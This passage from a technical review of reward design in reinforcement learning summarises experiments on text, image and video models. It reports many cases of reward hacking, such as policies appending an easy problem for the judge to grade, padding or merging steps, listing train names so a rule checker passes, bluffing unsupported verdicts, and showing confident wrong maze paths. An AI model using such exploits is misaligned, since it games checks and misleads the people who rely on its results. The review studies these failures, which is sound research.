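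On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 54.8% after training with the hybrid reward and 51.8% after training with tests alone. That is a difference of 15 tasks, which chance could produce. The hybrid reward also led on four other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
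| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and learned score | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Learned score | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The learned score alone gave faster progress than the tests at first, but weaker progress later. Shum and colleagues attribute the early speed to the score's continuous values and the later weakness to its errors. With tests alone, the agent improved slowly and levelled off early. Theory predicts this pattern for a sparse but mostly accurate reward and a dense but less accurate one.

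A common test of reward models, using them to pick the best of several attempts, can be a poor predictor of how well they work in training. When Shum and colleagues tested two early scorers this way, one raised the success rate by 4.7 points and the other by 4.5. As training rewards, the first gave steady improvement, but the second made the run collapse. Picking the best attempt depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score.

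The second scorer was worse at separating successes from failures throughout the ranking. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, was 0.095 lower. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was about three times as large. Because the scorers differed in both respects, the comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse.

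Shum and colleagues ran tests to label the learned score's training examples, so the score was not independent of tests. The benchmarks also use tests to decide whether a problem is solved, so if the agent had learned to write wrong patches that pass, those patches would count as successes. The experiment therefore shows that a learned score can make test-based training more efficient, but not that it improves the code in ways that tests don't measure.

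### A judge in place of the answer key

In mathematics, a learned judge can compete with a check against the correct answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built a judge without stored answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each step of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, and the majority vote labelled the step correct or incorrect. A 14-billion-parameter judge learned from these labels to explain and grade each step before giving a final verdict.

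Rahman and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems. Average accuracy on six test sets rose from 34.5% to 43.9% with answer matching and to 47.4% with the judge.

On two of the sets, the judge's lead is one problem out of 30. However, averaging over 16 attempts per problem gives almost the same overall lead, 45.2% against 41.4%. The judge can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps, which answer matching can't do. It also transfers some of the 32-billion-parameter model's knowledge, so the result doesn't show that judging is inherently better than answer matching. A judge that graded the steps without explaining its reasons averaged 44.1%, about the same as answer matching.

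The judge worked this well only after the researchers blocked a severe hack. In the first runs, the judge read the whole response. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve, and the judge graded the appended problem. With the two judges that graded steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test sets fell almost to zero. With a judge that gave only a final verdict, training went smoothly until about update 400 and then collapsed too.

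A simple program fixed the problem by setting the reward to zero unless the response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. The successful reward therefore combined a programmatic check of the format with the judge's decision about whether the mathematics was right.

Rewarding individual steps led to two more hacks. One reward was

r = 0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × v

where k of the n steps are correct and v is 1 if the judge accepts the solution. A policy can raise k/n by adding easy steps. If 3 of 19 steps are wrong, 84% are correct, and adding 20 trivial steps raises this to 92%. In one example from the paper, the solution to a problem grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270, with simple additions split into several calculations.

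Another reward gave each correct step a value of 1 divided by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, but a correct solution written as a single step earned 1. The policy learned to put everything into one step. Both formulas were meant to give more detailed feedback, but they also let the policy increase its reward just by changing a solution's layout.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement by treating the most common of 16 answers as correct. For about 150 updates, this worked roughly as well as answer matching. The run then collapsed as the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

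### Lists that pass for rules

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 chose rule-based rewards for reasoning partly to avoid hacks of learned graders. But a policy can also exploit a rule-based reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) shows this with a puzzle about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

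Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames every train and car before applying the rule, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names does not. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 updates, one with each checker, and tested each copy with both checkers.

With the simple checker, the two scores rose together until about update 250. The simple score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the reward, so they are strong evidence that the simple checker caused the hacking, although each was done only once.

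The paper's evidence from released models is harder to interpret. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times and GPT-5 took it 4 times, while GPT-4o and several other models never did. GPT-5 mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. However, they only presume that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models this way, and GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cases. Two Olmo-3 models that were trained with verifiable rewards never took the shortcut. A better comparison is between Olmo-3 32B, which took it in no puzzles, and Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training and took it in 13. That difference is consistent with their conclusion but small.

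Moya and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and others in which reinforcement learning amplified hacks that models had already learned during fine-tuning.

### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

A model can also exploit a check by making a claim that the check can't test, as in the bug-finding task of Bottman and Oblomkov. They tested their rule that honest verdicts survive if pr/b is above 1, where p is the initial success rate, r the reward for a supported honest verdict and b the reward for an unconfirmed one. They used seven conditions, four with logic puzzles, two with code models and one with school mathematics. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six conditions, the highest ratio at which every run collapsed was between 0.60 and 0.95. No run collapsed in the seventh.

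The mathematics condition uses a reward that developers might choose to discourage guessing. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a positive expected reward when λ is less than p/(1 − p). The model answered about 70% of the problems correctly, which puts the threshold at about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering "I don't know" to nearly every problem, including ones it had been able to solve.

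The rule predicts the early part of a run less well. At a ratio of 1.25, where the rule predicts honest verdicts, one code model identified only 26% of buggy programs after 10 updates. The training set also contained correct programs, and rewarding the verdict "correct" on those made the same verdict more likely on buggy ones. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model on buggy programs alone, it identified 92% of them after 10 updates. By update 30, however, it was calling every correct program buggy.

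They also tested whether the models that collapsed on the simpler puzzles could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked a random puzzle of one kind above a random puzzle of the other 92% to 99% of the time. The paper calls the behaviour bluffing because the models' activations still contained this information but their answers no longer reflected it.

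These experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds are based on a single run at each end. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that adding GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would lower the threshold for one of their puzzle models to r = b, a ratio of 0.77. A developer using standard GRPO would therefore have to recalculate the threshold.

### Improvement from random rewards

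A rise in accuracy isn't always evidence that the policy learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. These spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

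Random rewards should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Training therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, and its answers are more accurate when it does. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

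Memorisation may also contribute. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues present evidence that Qwen2.5 models had already seen some popular test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Weak baselines could also explain some apparent gains. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue that several papers had underestimated how well their models performed before training.

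Rahman and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model with random rewards as a control, and its accuracy stayed at its starting level of about 30% on three test sets. This is probably because they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was already 79% before reinforcement learning, so it may have had little left to gain from a change of style. The control result makes it much more likely that the policy learned something from both the judge and the answer check.

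The lottery that Bottman and Oblomkov used is a more precise control because it initially gives the same average reward as the checker. At ratios where honest verdicts survived under both, the share of attempts with valid evidence rose from 77% to 86% or 87% with the checker but stayed at 77% with the lottery. The extra improvement at these ratios must come from the information in the check.

Shum and colleagues don't report a run with random rewards. Their comparison between rewards is still informative, because any gain the agent would have made with random rewards should affect all the runs similarly. The poor results with the badly calibrated scorer also suggest that the agent doesn't improve under just any reward. But without a random-reward control, the experiment can't show how much of each gain came from the reward's information. The same problem matters less for the constraint experiments,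 whose main finding is a loss of quality, and for the two train-puzzle runs, which differ only in the checker.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

Even when a verifiable reward improves a model, it may only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with verifiable rewards scored higher than their base models at small k but lower at large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made correct solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

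The curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and training produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves 5% on average. With 100 attempts, the base model solves about 99%, while the trained model still solves 60%.

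Wen, Liu and colleagues object that allowing a large number of attempts, k, gives credit for lucky guesses (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. When they counted a success only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every k they tested. They used a language model to judge the reasoning, so their results are subject to the errors of a learned grader.

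Other researchers have replied that the original experiments used too little training or unsuitable tasks. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics problems training did little or nothing to expand what the model could solve.

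Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used invented text functions in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, so that the task could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They first taught a model each function separately and then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model learned to handle longer combinations than those in this training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. This is good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can teach a model to combine skills in a new way, but the model had to learn the separate skills first.

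The GSM8K runs of Nie and colleagues left too little room for improvement to settle the question. The pass@k results of Rahman and colleagues allow a comparison between answer matching and a learned judge. These are averages over their six test sets:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% | 50.0% |
| Answer matching | 43.9% | 59.5% |
| Judge with written reasons | 47.4% | 61.9% |

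Answer matching leads the starting model by about 9.5 points at both one attempt and 16. The judge's lead over answer matching shrinks slightly, from 3.5 points to 2.5. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the starting model overtaking the trained models later, because Yue and colleagues often saw this happen only after dozens or hundreds of attempts. The starting model here had also been trained on worked solutions from a larger model, and Yue and colleagues found that such training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

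## Training experiments with image generators

Researchers can compare rewards for images as they do for text, by training copies of one generator with different rewards. Judging the results is harder, because a program can count the zebras in a picture but can't measure how good the picture is. Most measures of quality in these experiments are therefore learned scores themselves.

### Early runs on an aesthetic score

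In 2023, Black and colleagues used an algorithm called DDPO to train Stable Diffusion to score higher on the LAION aesthetics predictor. In the same year, Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. DRaFT calculates how the score changes with each pixel and passes that information back through the denoising steps, so it can't use a grader that returns only a count. In 2024, Deng, Wang and colleagues introduced *PRDP*, which trains the generator to predict the difference in reward between two of its own images. All three methods raised the aesthetic score, but with enough training the images became more alike or no longer matched the prompt.

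The aesthetics predictor does not take the prompt as input, so a picture gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a lighthouse. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward produces the highest-scoring picture for every prompt.

Other rewards went wrong in the DDPO experiments. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, the generator ended up producing noise, which is hard to compress. The grader measured file size perfectly, but file size isn't what people want from a picture. The researchers also asked for a given number of animals and had a vision-language model judge the result. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and the judge accepted it.

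### How Flow-GRPO explores

To give each step a probability that GRPO can adjust, Liu and colleagues swap some of the noise in the image for fresh noise. At time t, the current image x is a mixture of a finished picture, with weight 1 − t, and noise, with weight t. Generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0 in steps of length Δt:

x_next = x − [v + (σ²/2t) · n] Δt + σ√Δt · ε

Here v is the velocity the network predicts, n = x + (1 − t)v is the resulting estimate of the remaining noise, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. If σ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary deterministic step. Otherwise the term with n removes extra old noise, and the last term replaces it with new noise.

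The formula σ = a√(t/(1 − t)) sets the amount of new noise, which is largest early in generation. With a = 0.1, the policy explored little and the reward rose slowly. Learning sped up as a increased to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 gave no further benefit. Larger values ruined the images, so the reward fell to zero and training failed.

The KL penalty for one such step is the squared distance between the trained and starting models' average next images, divided by 2σ²Δt.

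Generating training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only compares them with one another.

### Gains in counting and lettering

Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's object checks, lettering and PickScore, using groups of 24 images. The GenEval checks give partial credit. They use the counting rule from the zebra example, and they also give an image part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the objects' position or colour is also right. The researchers used more prompts for the tasks where the model was weakest, with seven on position for every five on counting and none on single objects.

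| GenEval task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% |
| Relative position | 24% | 99% |
| Matching colours to objects | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84% overall on the same benchmark. The trained model also scored 90% overall on 20 kinds of object that its training prompts had left out, up from 64%. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

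This experiment can't show how much partial credit helped, because no run used a strict check. Sparsity may not have been a serious problem. If every position prompt had the average success rate of 24%, all 24 images would fail in only about 0.1% of groups. Harder prompts would produce groups with no successes more often, and partial credit would help most on those prompts.

The same object detector supplied the reward and the final GenEval score. If the generator had learned to draw objects that the detector misidentified as correct, those mistakes would have raised the score. Much of the gain seems to be real, however, because the model also improved on T2I-CompBench++, a broader benchmark with its own graders. Its score for positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and for numbers of objects from 0.59 to 0.68, while its score for textures fell slightly.

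For lettering, the reported accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. This is the average reward, which gives credit for partly correct text, so it doesn't mean that 92% of the images had every letter right.

### Runs with and without a KL penalty

For each reward, Liu and colleagues also trained a model without a KL penalty. They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the checks. Their measures included DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates distortion and damaged texture, with higher scores for cleaner images. The other two are learned measures of preference.

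| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Object checks | no | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Object checks | yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Lettering | no | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Lettering | yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
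| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Training on the checks badly damaged the images unless the penalty was used. Models trained with the penalty did almost as well on the checks and kept nearly all of their original image quality. However, they took longer to reach the same reward, and reward hacking still occurred on some prompts.

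This fits the formula for the penalised optimum, which keeps the proportions among passing outputs unchanged. Among pictures with four giraffes, the ratio of clear to murky ones stays the same as before training. Without the penalty, a generator that always draws four murky giraffes scores as well as any other under the objective, and nothing pulls training back towards clear pictures.

Liu and colleagues found that the KL penalty gave better images at the same reward. It was much less useful when Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against learned scores, where its effect resembled stopping training early. The difference may come from the kind of error in the reward. Image quality hardly affects an object check, so the penalty can keep the image generator close to the starting model without lowering the reward. A learned score can be higher for a bad output, and in that case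 staying close to the starting model can lower the reward.

Training on PickScore without the penalty produced a different failure. The quality measures stayed high, but the images converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The measures in the table can't detect this because each scores one image at a time. Liu and colleagues show the collapse with example images instead of a diversity measure.

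A continuous score makes the policy likely to collapse to a single image per prompt. For most prompts, one image scores slightly higher than all the others, so a policy trained without a penalty earns the most reward by drawing only that image. A reward based on object count gives full reward to every image with the right number of objects, so it favours none of them, although training can still drift towards whichever correct images the policy already draws most often.

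### Four rewards on another generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards on Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens in the way a language model writes text. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained for about 3,000 steps on each of these rewards:

- HPS, a preference score learned from human choices between images
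- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Each reward mostly improved measures similar to itself. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's score and the match with the prompt. The pictures became vivid and oversaturated, and the smaller model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the judge improved the match with the prompt but lowered preference and aesthetic scores. Those models produced simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and the pictures were less varied and less realistic.

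The model trained on the mixture of HPS and the detector improved more steadily and evenly, but it still produced saturated, unrealistic pictures. Hong and colleagues attribute this to training that leaned towards HPS.

Every model generated objects with impossible structure, such as warped tennis rackets and people with extra limbs. In one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. The detector can find a racket without detecting that its frame is bent, and a preference score may be more sensitive to colour than to anatomy.

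### Which graders notice deformed objects

To test this explanation, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had marked one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. A grader received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Grader | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
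| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector and the preference scores differ in how often they tie, which accuracy alone doesn't show. HPS nearly always gave the two images in a pair different scores, but its choice was little better than chance. The detector gave equal scores to 71% of the pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. In a GRPO group, a tie gives neither image an advantage over the other, while a wrong ranking reinforces the flawed image. The aesthetics predictor is worse than no signal here because it preferred the flawed image in 58% of pairs.

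Even so, training on the detector produced artifacts. When deformed and well-formed objects get the same reward, training doesn't discourage the deformed ones, so they can spread if they accompany something that raises the reward. For example, drawing an object twice may make the detector more likely to find it.

ArtifactReward is the grader that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is

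p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The vision-language model itself stays unchanged. An automatic procedure rewrites the question instead, using about 200 labelled images. It starts from a short question, collects the images that the model gets wrong, asks for improved wording and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The final wording tells the model to look for faults such as odd lighting and badly blended objects, and to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

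The pair test favours ArtifactReward because the researchers tuned it for this exact distinction and did not tune the other graders. A better test is whether ArtifactReward improves training.

### Results with ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues repeated each run with ArtifactReward added. They also included T2I-R1, an existing method whose reward combines HPS, the detector, the fine-tuned judge and a model that answers questions about the image. The table gives overall scores on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. One prompt is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and a correct image shows mooncakes. GPT-4o grades the images, weighting consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%.

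| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1's mixture | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

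At 1 billion parameters, every trained model beat the untrained one, despite the artifacts. Even the realism scores rose, from 0.36 to 0.45 with HPS and to 0.41 with the detector. Performance on the wider goal improved, so by this measure the runs weren't reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The small model's images were poor to begin with, so even a flawed reward could improve them.

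Training the stronger 7-billion-parameter model on HPS lowered its overall score, while training it on the detector left that score unchanged. Realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with HPS and to 0.52 with the detector. A reward that helps a weak generator can therefore harm a stronger one, and an experiment on a small model may not reveal this.

Adding ArtifactReward raised the overall score in all ten comparisons. Realism improved most for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS, rising from 0.47 to 0.66. Aesthetic scores usually fell, probably because the images were less saturated. On EvalAlign, which measures how faithfully an image depicts its subject, training with HPS or the fine-tuned judge slightly lowered the scores of both model sizes, while training with the detector slightly raised them. Adding ArtifactReward improved the EvalAlign score in every run.

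ArtifactReward and these benchmarks all use language models or vision-language models as judges. Such models often make the same mistakes, so human ratings are needed to confirm the improvements.

### Do checks harm images more than a preference score?

Results in *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that an object check is a less safe reward than a learned quality score, even though a policy can't satisfy it with attractive colours. Wang, Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty, then measured quality as the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the untrained model's score. The table adds the DeQA scores from Liu and colleagues' own runs without the penalty.

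| Training reward | Updates | Average quality | DeQA | GenEval | Lettering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 1.00 | 4.07 | 63% | 58% |
| Object checks | 1,860 | 0.84 | 2.77 | 94% | 59% |
| Lettering | 480 | 0.88 | 3.66 | 52% | 94% |
| PickScore | 1,020 | 1.16 | 4.16 | 67% | 64% |

The quality measure favours the model trained on PickScore. Its three components are preference models trained on the same kind of data as PickScore, so they probably share some of its errors. The researchers also measured quality on prompts from PickScore's validation set, which are similar to the prompts used to train that model. The other models were trained on short templates, such as a photo of a certain object or a sign with certain words, so some of their decline may come from the narrow prompts and not from the reward.

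But other evidence in the table supports the ranking. DeQA measures distortion rather than predicting which image people prefer, and it also shows severe damage from training on the object checks and none from training on PickScore. The GenEval and lettering scores come from checks that don't depend on taste. PickScore training raised both a little, whereas lettering training cut the GenEval score from 63% to 52%. During lettering training, text filled more and more of the image until little of the scene remained. The number of updates doesn't explain the results, since the lettering run was the shortest.

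These measures can't detect the kind of damage that PickScore causes. In example images from the PickScore run, different starting noise gave nearly identical faces, and the bodies had distorted proportions. In tests by Hong and colleagues, HPS and DeQA were close to chance at recognising structural flaws, and no score for a single image can detect a loss of variety. Wang and colleagues asked people to compare images, but only from two algorithms trained with the same reward, so the answers don't show which reward is better.

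Without a KL penalty, the object and lettering checks degraded individual images more visibly than PickScore did. PickScore kept images attractive but reduced their variety and sometimes distorted anatomy. Liu and colleagues found little deterioration from any of the three rewards when they used the penalty.

### Damage that comes from the algorithm

Wang and colleagues trace some of the harm to GRPO's clipping, which is supposed to limit how strongly one batch reinforces an output. Let Δμ be the difference between the old and new models' average next images. The logarithm of the probability ratio ρ for a denoising step is then

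log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − (Δμ · ε) / (σ√Δt)

The part with ε averages zero, but the other part is always negative, so the ratio tends to fall below 1. Images with a positive advantage then rarely reach the upper limit. In the run the researchers examined, the upper limit never took effect, and the lower limit took effect only at the last step. The algorithm could therefore keep reinforcing high-scoring images without restraint.

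GRPO-Guard adds the missing amount back to log ρ and rescales the result so that the limits work similarly at every step. It also reduces the variation in update strength between denoising steps from about twentyfold to about 2.5-fold. The rewards reached almost the same level as before, while average quality rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for the object checks, from 0.88 to 0.99 for lettering and from 1.16 to 1.20 for PickScore. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each of the two checks also preferred the corrected algorithm's images.

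The correction removed nearly all of the measured loss for lettering, so the reward didn't make that loss unavoidable. Two thirds of the loss from the object checks remained. Wang and colleagues accept that their method can't remove flaws in the reward itself.

Wang and Yu found grain in Flow-GRPO's training images. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), reward models may also mistake this grain for fine texture, in which case training would reinforce it.

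### Results by late 2026

The best methods now score so high on GenEval that it barely separates them. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) collect published results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. The highest GenEval score is 97%, from TempFlow-GRPO, which gives denoising steps different weights. AWM scores 95% on both GenEval and lettering. The scores come from separate papers with different training lengths, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

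Papers also use the same names for different rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), the GenEval reward is 1 if an image passes every check and 0 otherwise, without the partial credit that Liu and colleagues give. The lettering reward in *DualHeads* (2026) is 1 if the requested text appears anywhere in the recognised text. A sign that reads "ZEBRA ZEBRA" when the prompt asked for "ZEBRA" would score 1 under this rule but 0 under the formula published by Liu and colleagues, because removing the extra word takes at least as many edits as the target has letters.

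More recent work has moved towards training one model on several rewards. Wang and Pang (2026) report in *DiffusionRVGE* that their model scores 94% on GenEval and 92% on lettering, close to the scores of the separate models that Liu and colleagues trained for each task. Its PickScore on DrawBench is 23.82, compared with 22.34 for the untrained model. Training took 404 GPU-hours, about a fifth of what Wang and Pang estimate for an earlier method, DiffusionNFT. Their model matched or beat DiffusionNFT's on seven of eight measures and scored slightly lower on aesthetics (5.95 against 6.01).

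Wang and Pang's method fits a linear model to a set of finished images to estimate which changes in an image raise the reward, then moves the generator in that direction. The way it gathers those images depends on the reward. For PickScore, small random variations around one image are enough, because the score responds to slight changes. When the reward is an object count, slight changes usually leave every image with the same reward, and the fit then gives no direction. Wang and Pang therefore start each image from independent noise when they train on GenEval, with 24 images per prompt. This addresses the uniform-group problem, here in a different algorithm, by making the samples more varied without changing the check.

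Newer preference scores can still favor flawed images. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a model trained on HPSv3, a successor to HPS, produced an image that scored high for its appealing look but violated details of the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, and adds a separate penalty for it.

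## Training experiments with video, speech and structured designs

A video can show an agent moving through a maze step by step, so a program can check each move as well as the final position. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare a model judge, a strict check and partial credit as rewards on the same task. The generator receives a picture of a maze and must produce a video in which an agent, such as a coloured ball, travels from the start to the goal.

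The researchers used Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video model with 5 billion parameters. They started from a version already trained on demonstration videos of solved mazes, then trained it with Flow-GRPO in groups of eight videos.

### Turning a path into a reward

An object tracker locates the agent in the first frame and follows its centre through the rest of the video. A program then compares the resulting steps with the optimal path and computes three scores:

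- exact match, which is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise
- precision, which is the share of steps completed before the first error
- maze fidelity, which is the average share of background pixels that stay close to their values in the first frame

The fidelity score is needed because a video model can change the maze, for example by removing a wall in the agent's way. The combined reward is

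R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × fidelity

Suppose the maze doesn't change and the agent takes 12 correct steps out of 20 before turning the wrong way. The strict check gives 0, and the combined reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. A perfect video scores 1 under both.

### Three rewards on regular mazes

The researchers compared the rewards on regular mazes, which are laid out on a grid:

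| Training | Exact match | Reached the goal | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| Demonstrations, then model judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Demonstrations, then exact match alone | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Demonstrations, then combined reward | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Combined reward without demonstrations | 0.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which ArtifactReward also uses, and it was prompted to decide whether the video solved the maze. Training against it made the generator worse. The generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores. In one example, the judge gave full marks to a video with visible glitches and wrote that there were none.

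This is a clear case of reward hacking, but it involved one small judge with no special training for mazes. The check also had the solution path, while the judge had a prompt describing the rules. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure came from using a learned grader and how much from grading without the solution path.

The paper's results don't support its claims that sparse rewards are insufficient and that exact match alone brought limited improvement. Exact match alone gained 25 percentage points, against 27.8 for the combined reward. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes, which would make the difference two mazes. Exact match alone also had slightly higher precision and produced paths with less redundant movement. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.1 made more difference than the choice between these rewards, lifting the combined reward's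 exact-match result to 66.7%.

The strict check probably worked because it wasn't very sparse here. If the starting model solved every maze with probability one third, all eight videos would get the same score in only 4% of groups, though variation in difficulty would raise that share. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes, the starting model's exact-match rate was 4.2%, and the same calculation gives 71%. Partial credit should help more on Sokoban, but the paper compares rewards only on regular mazes. It reports that precision alone beats the sparse rewards but gives no figures for that run.

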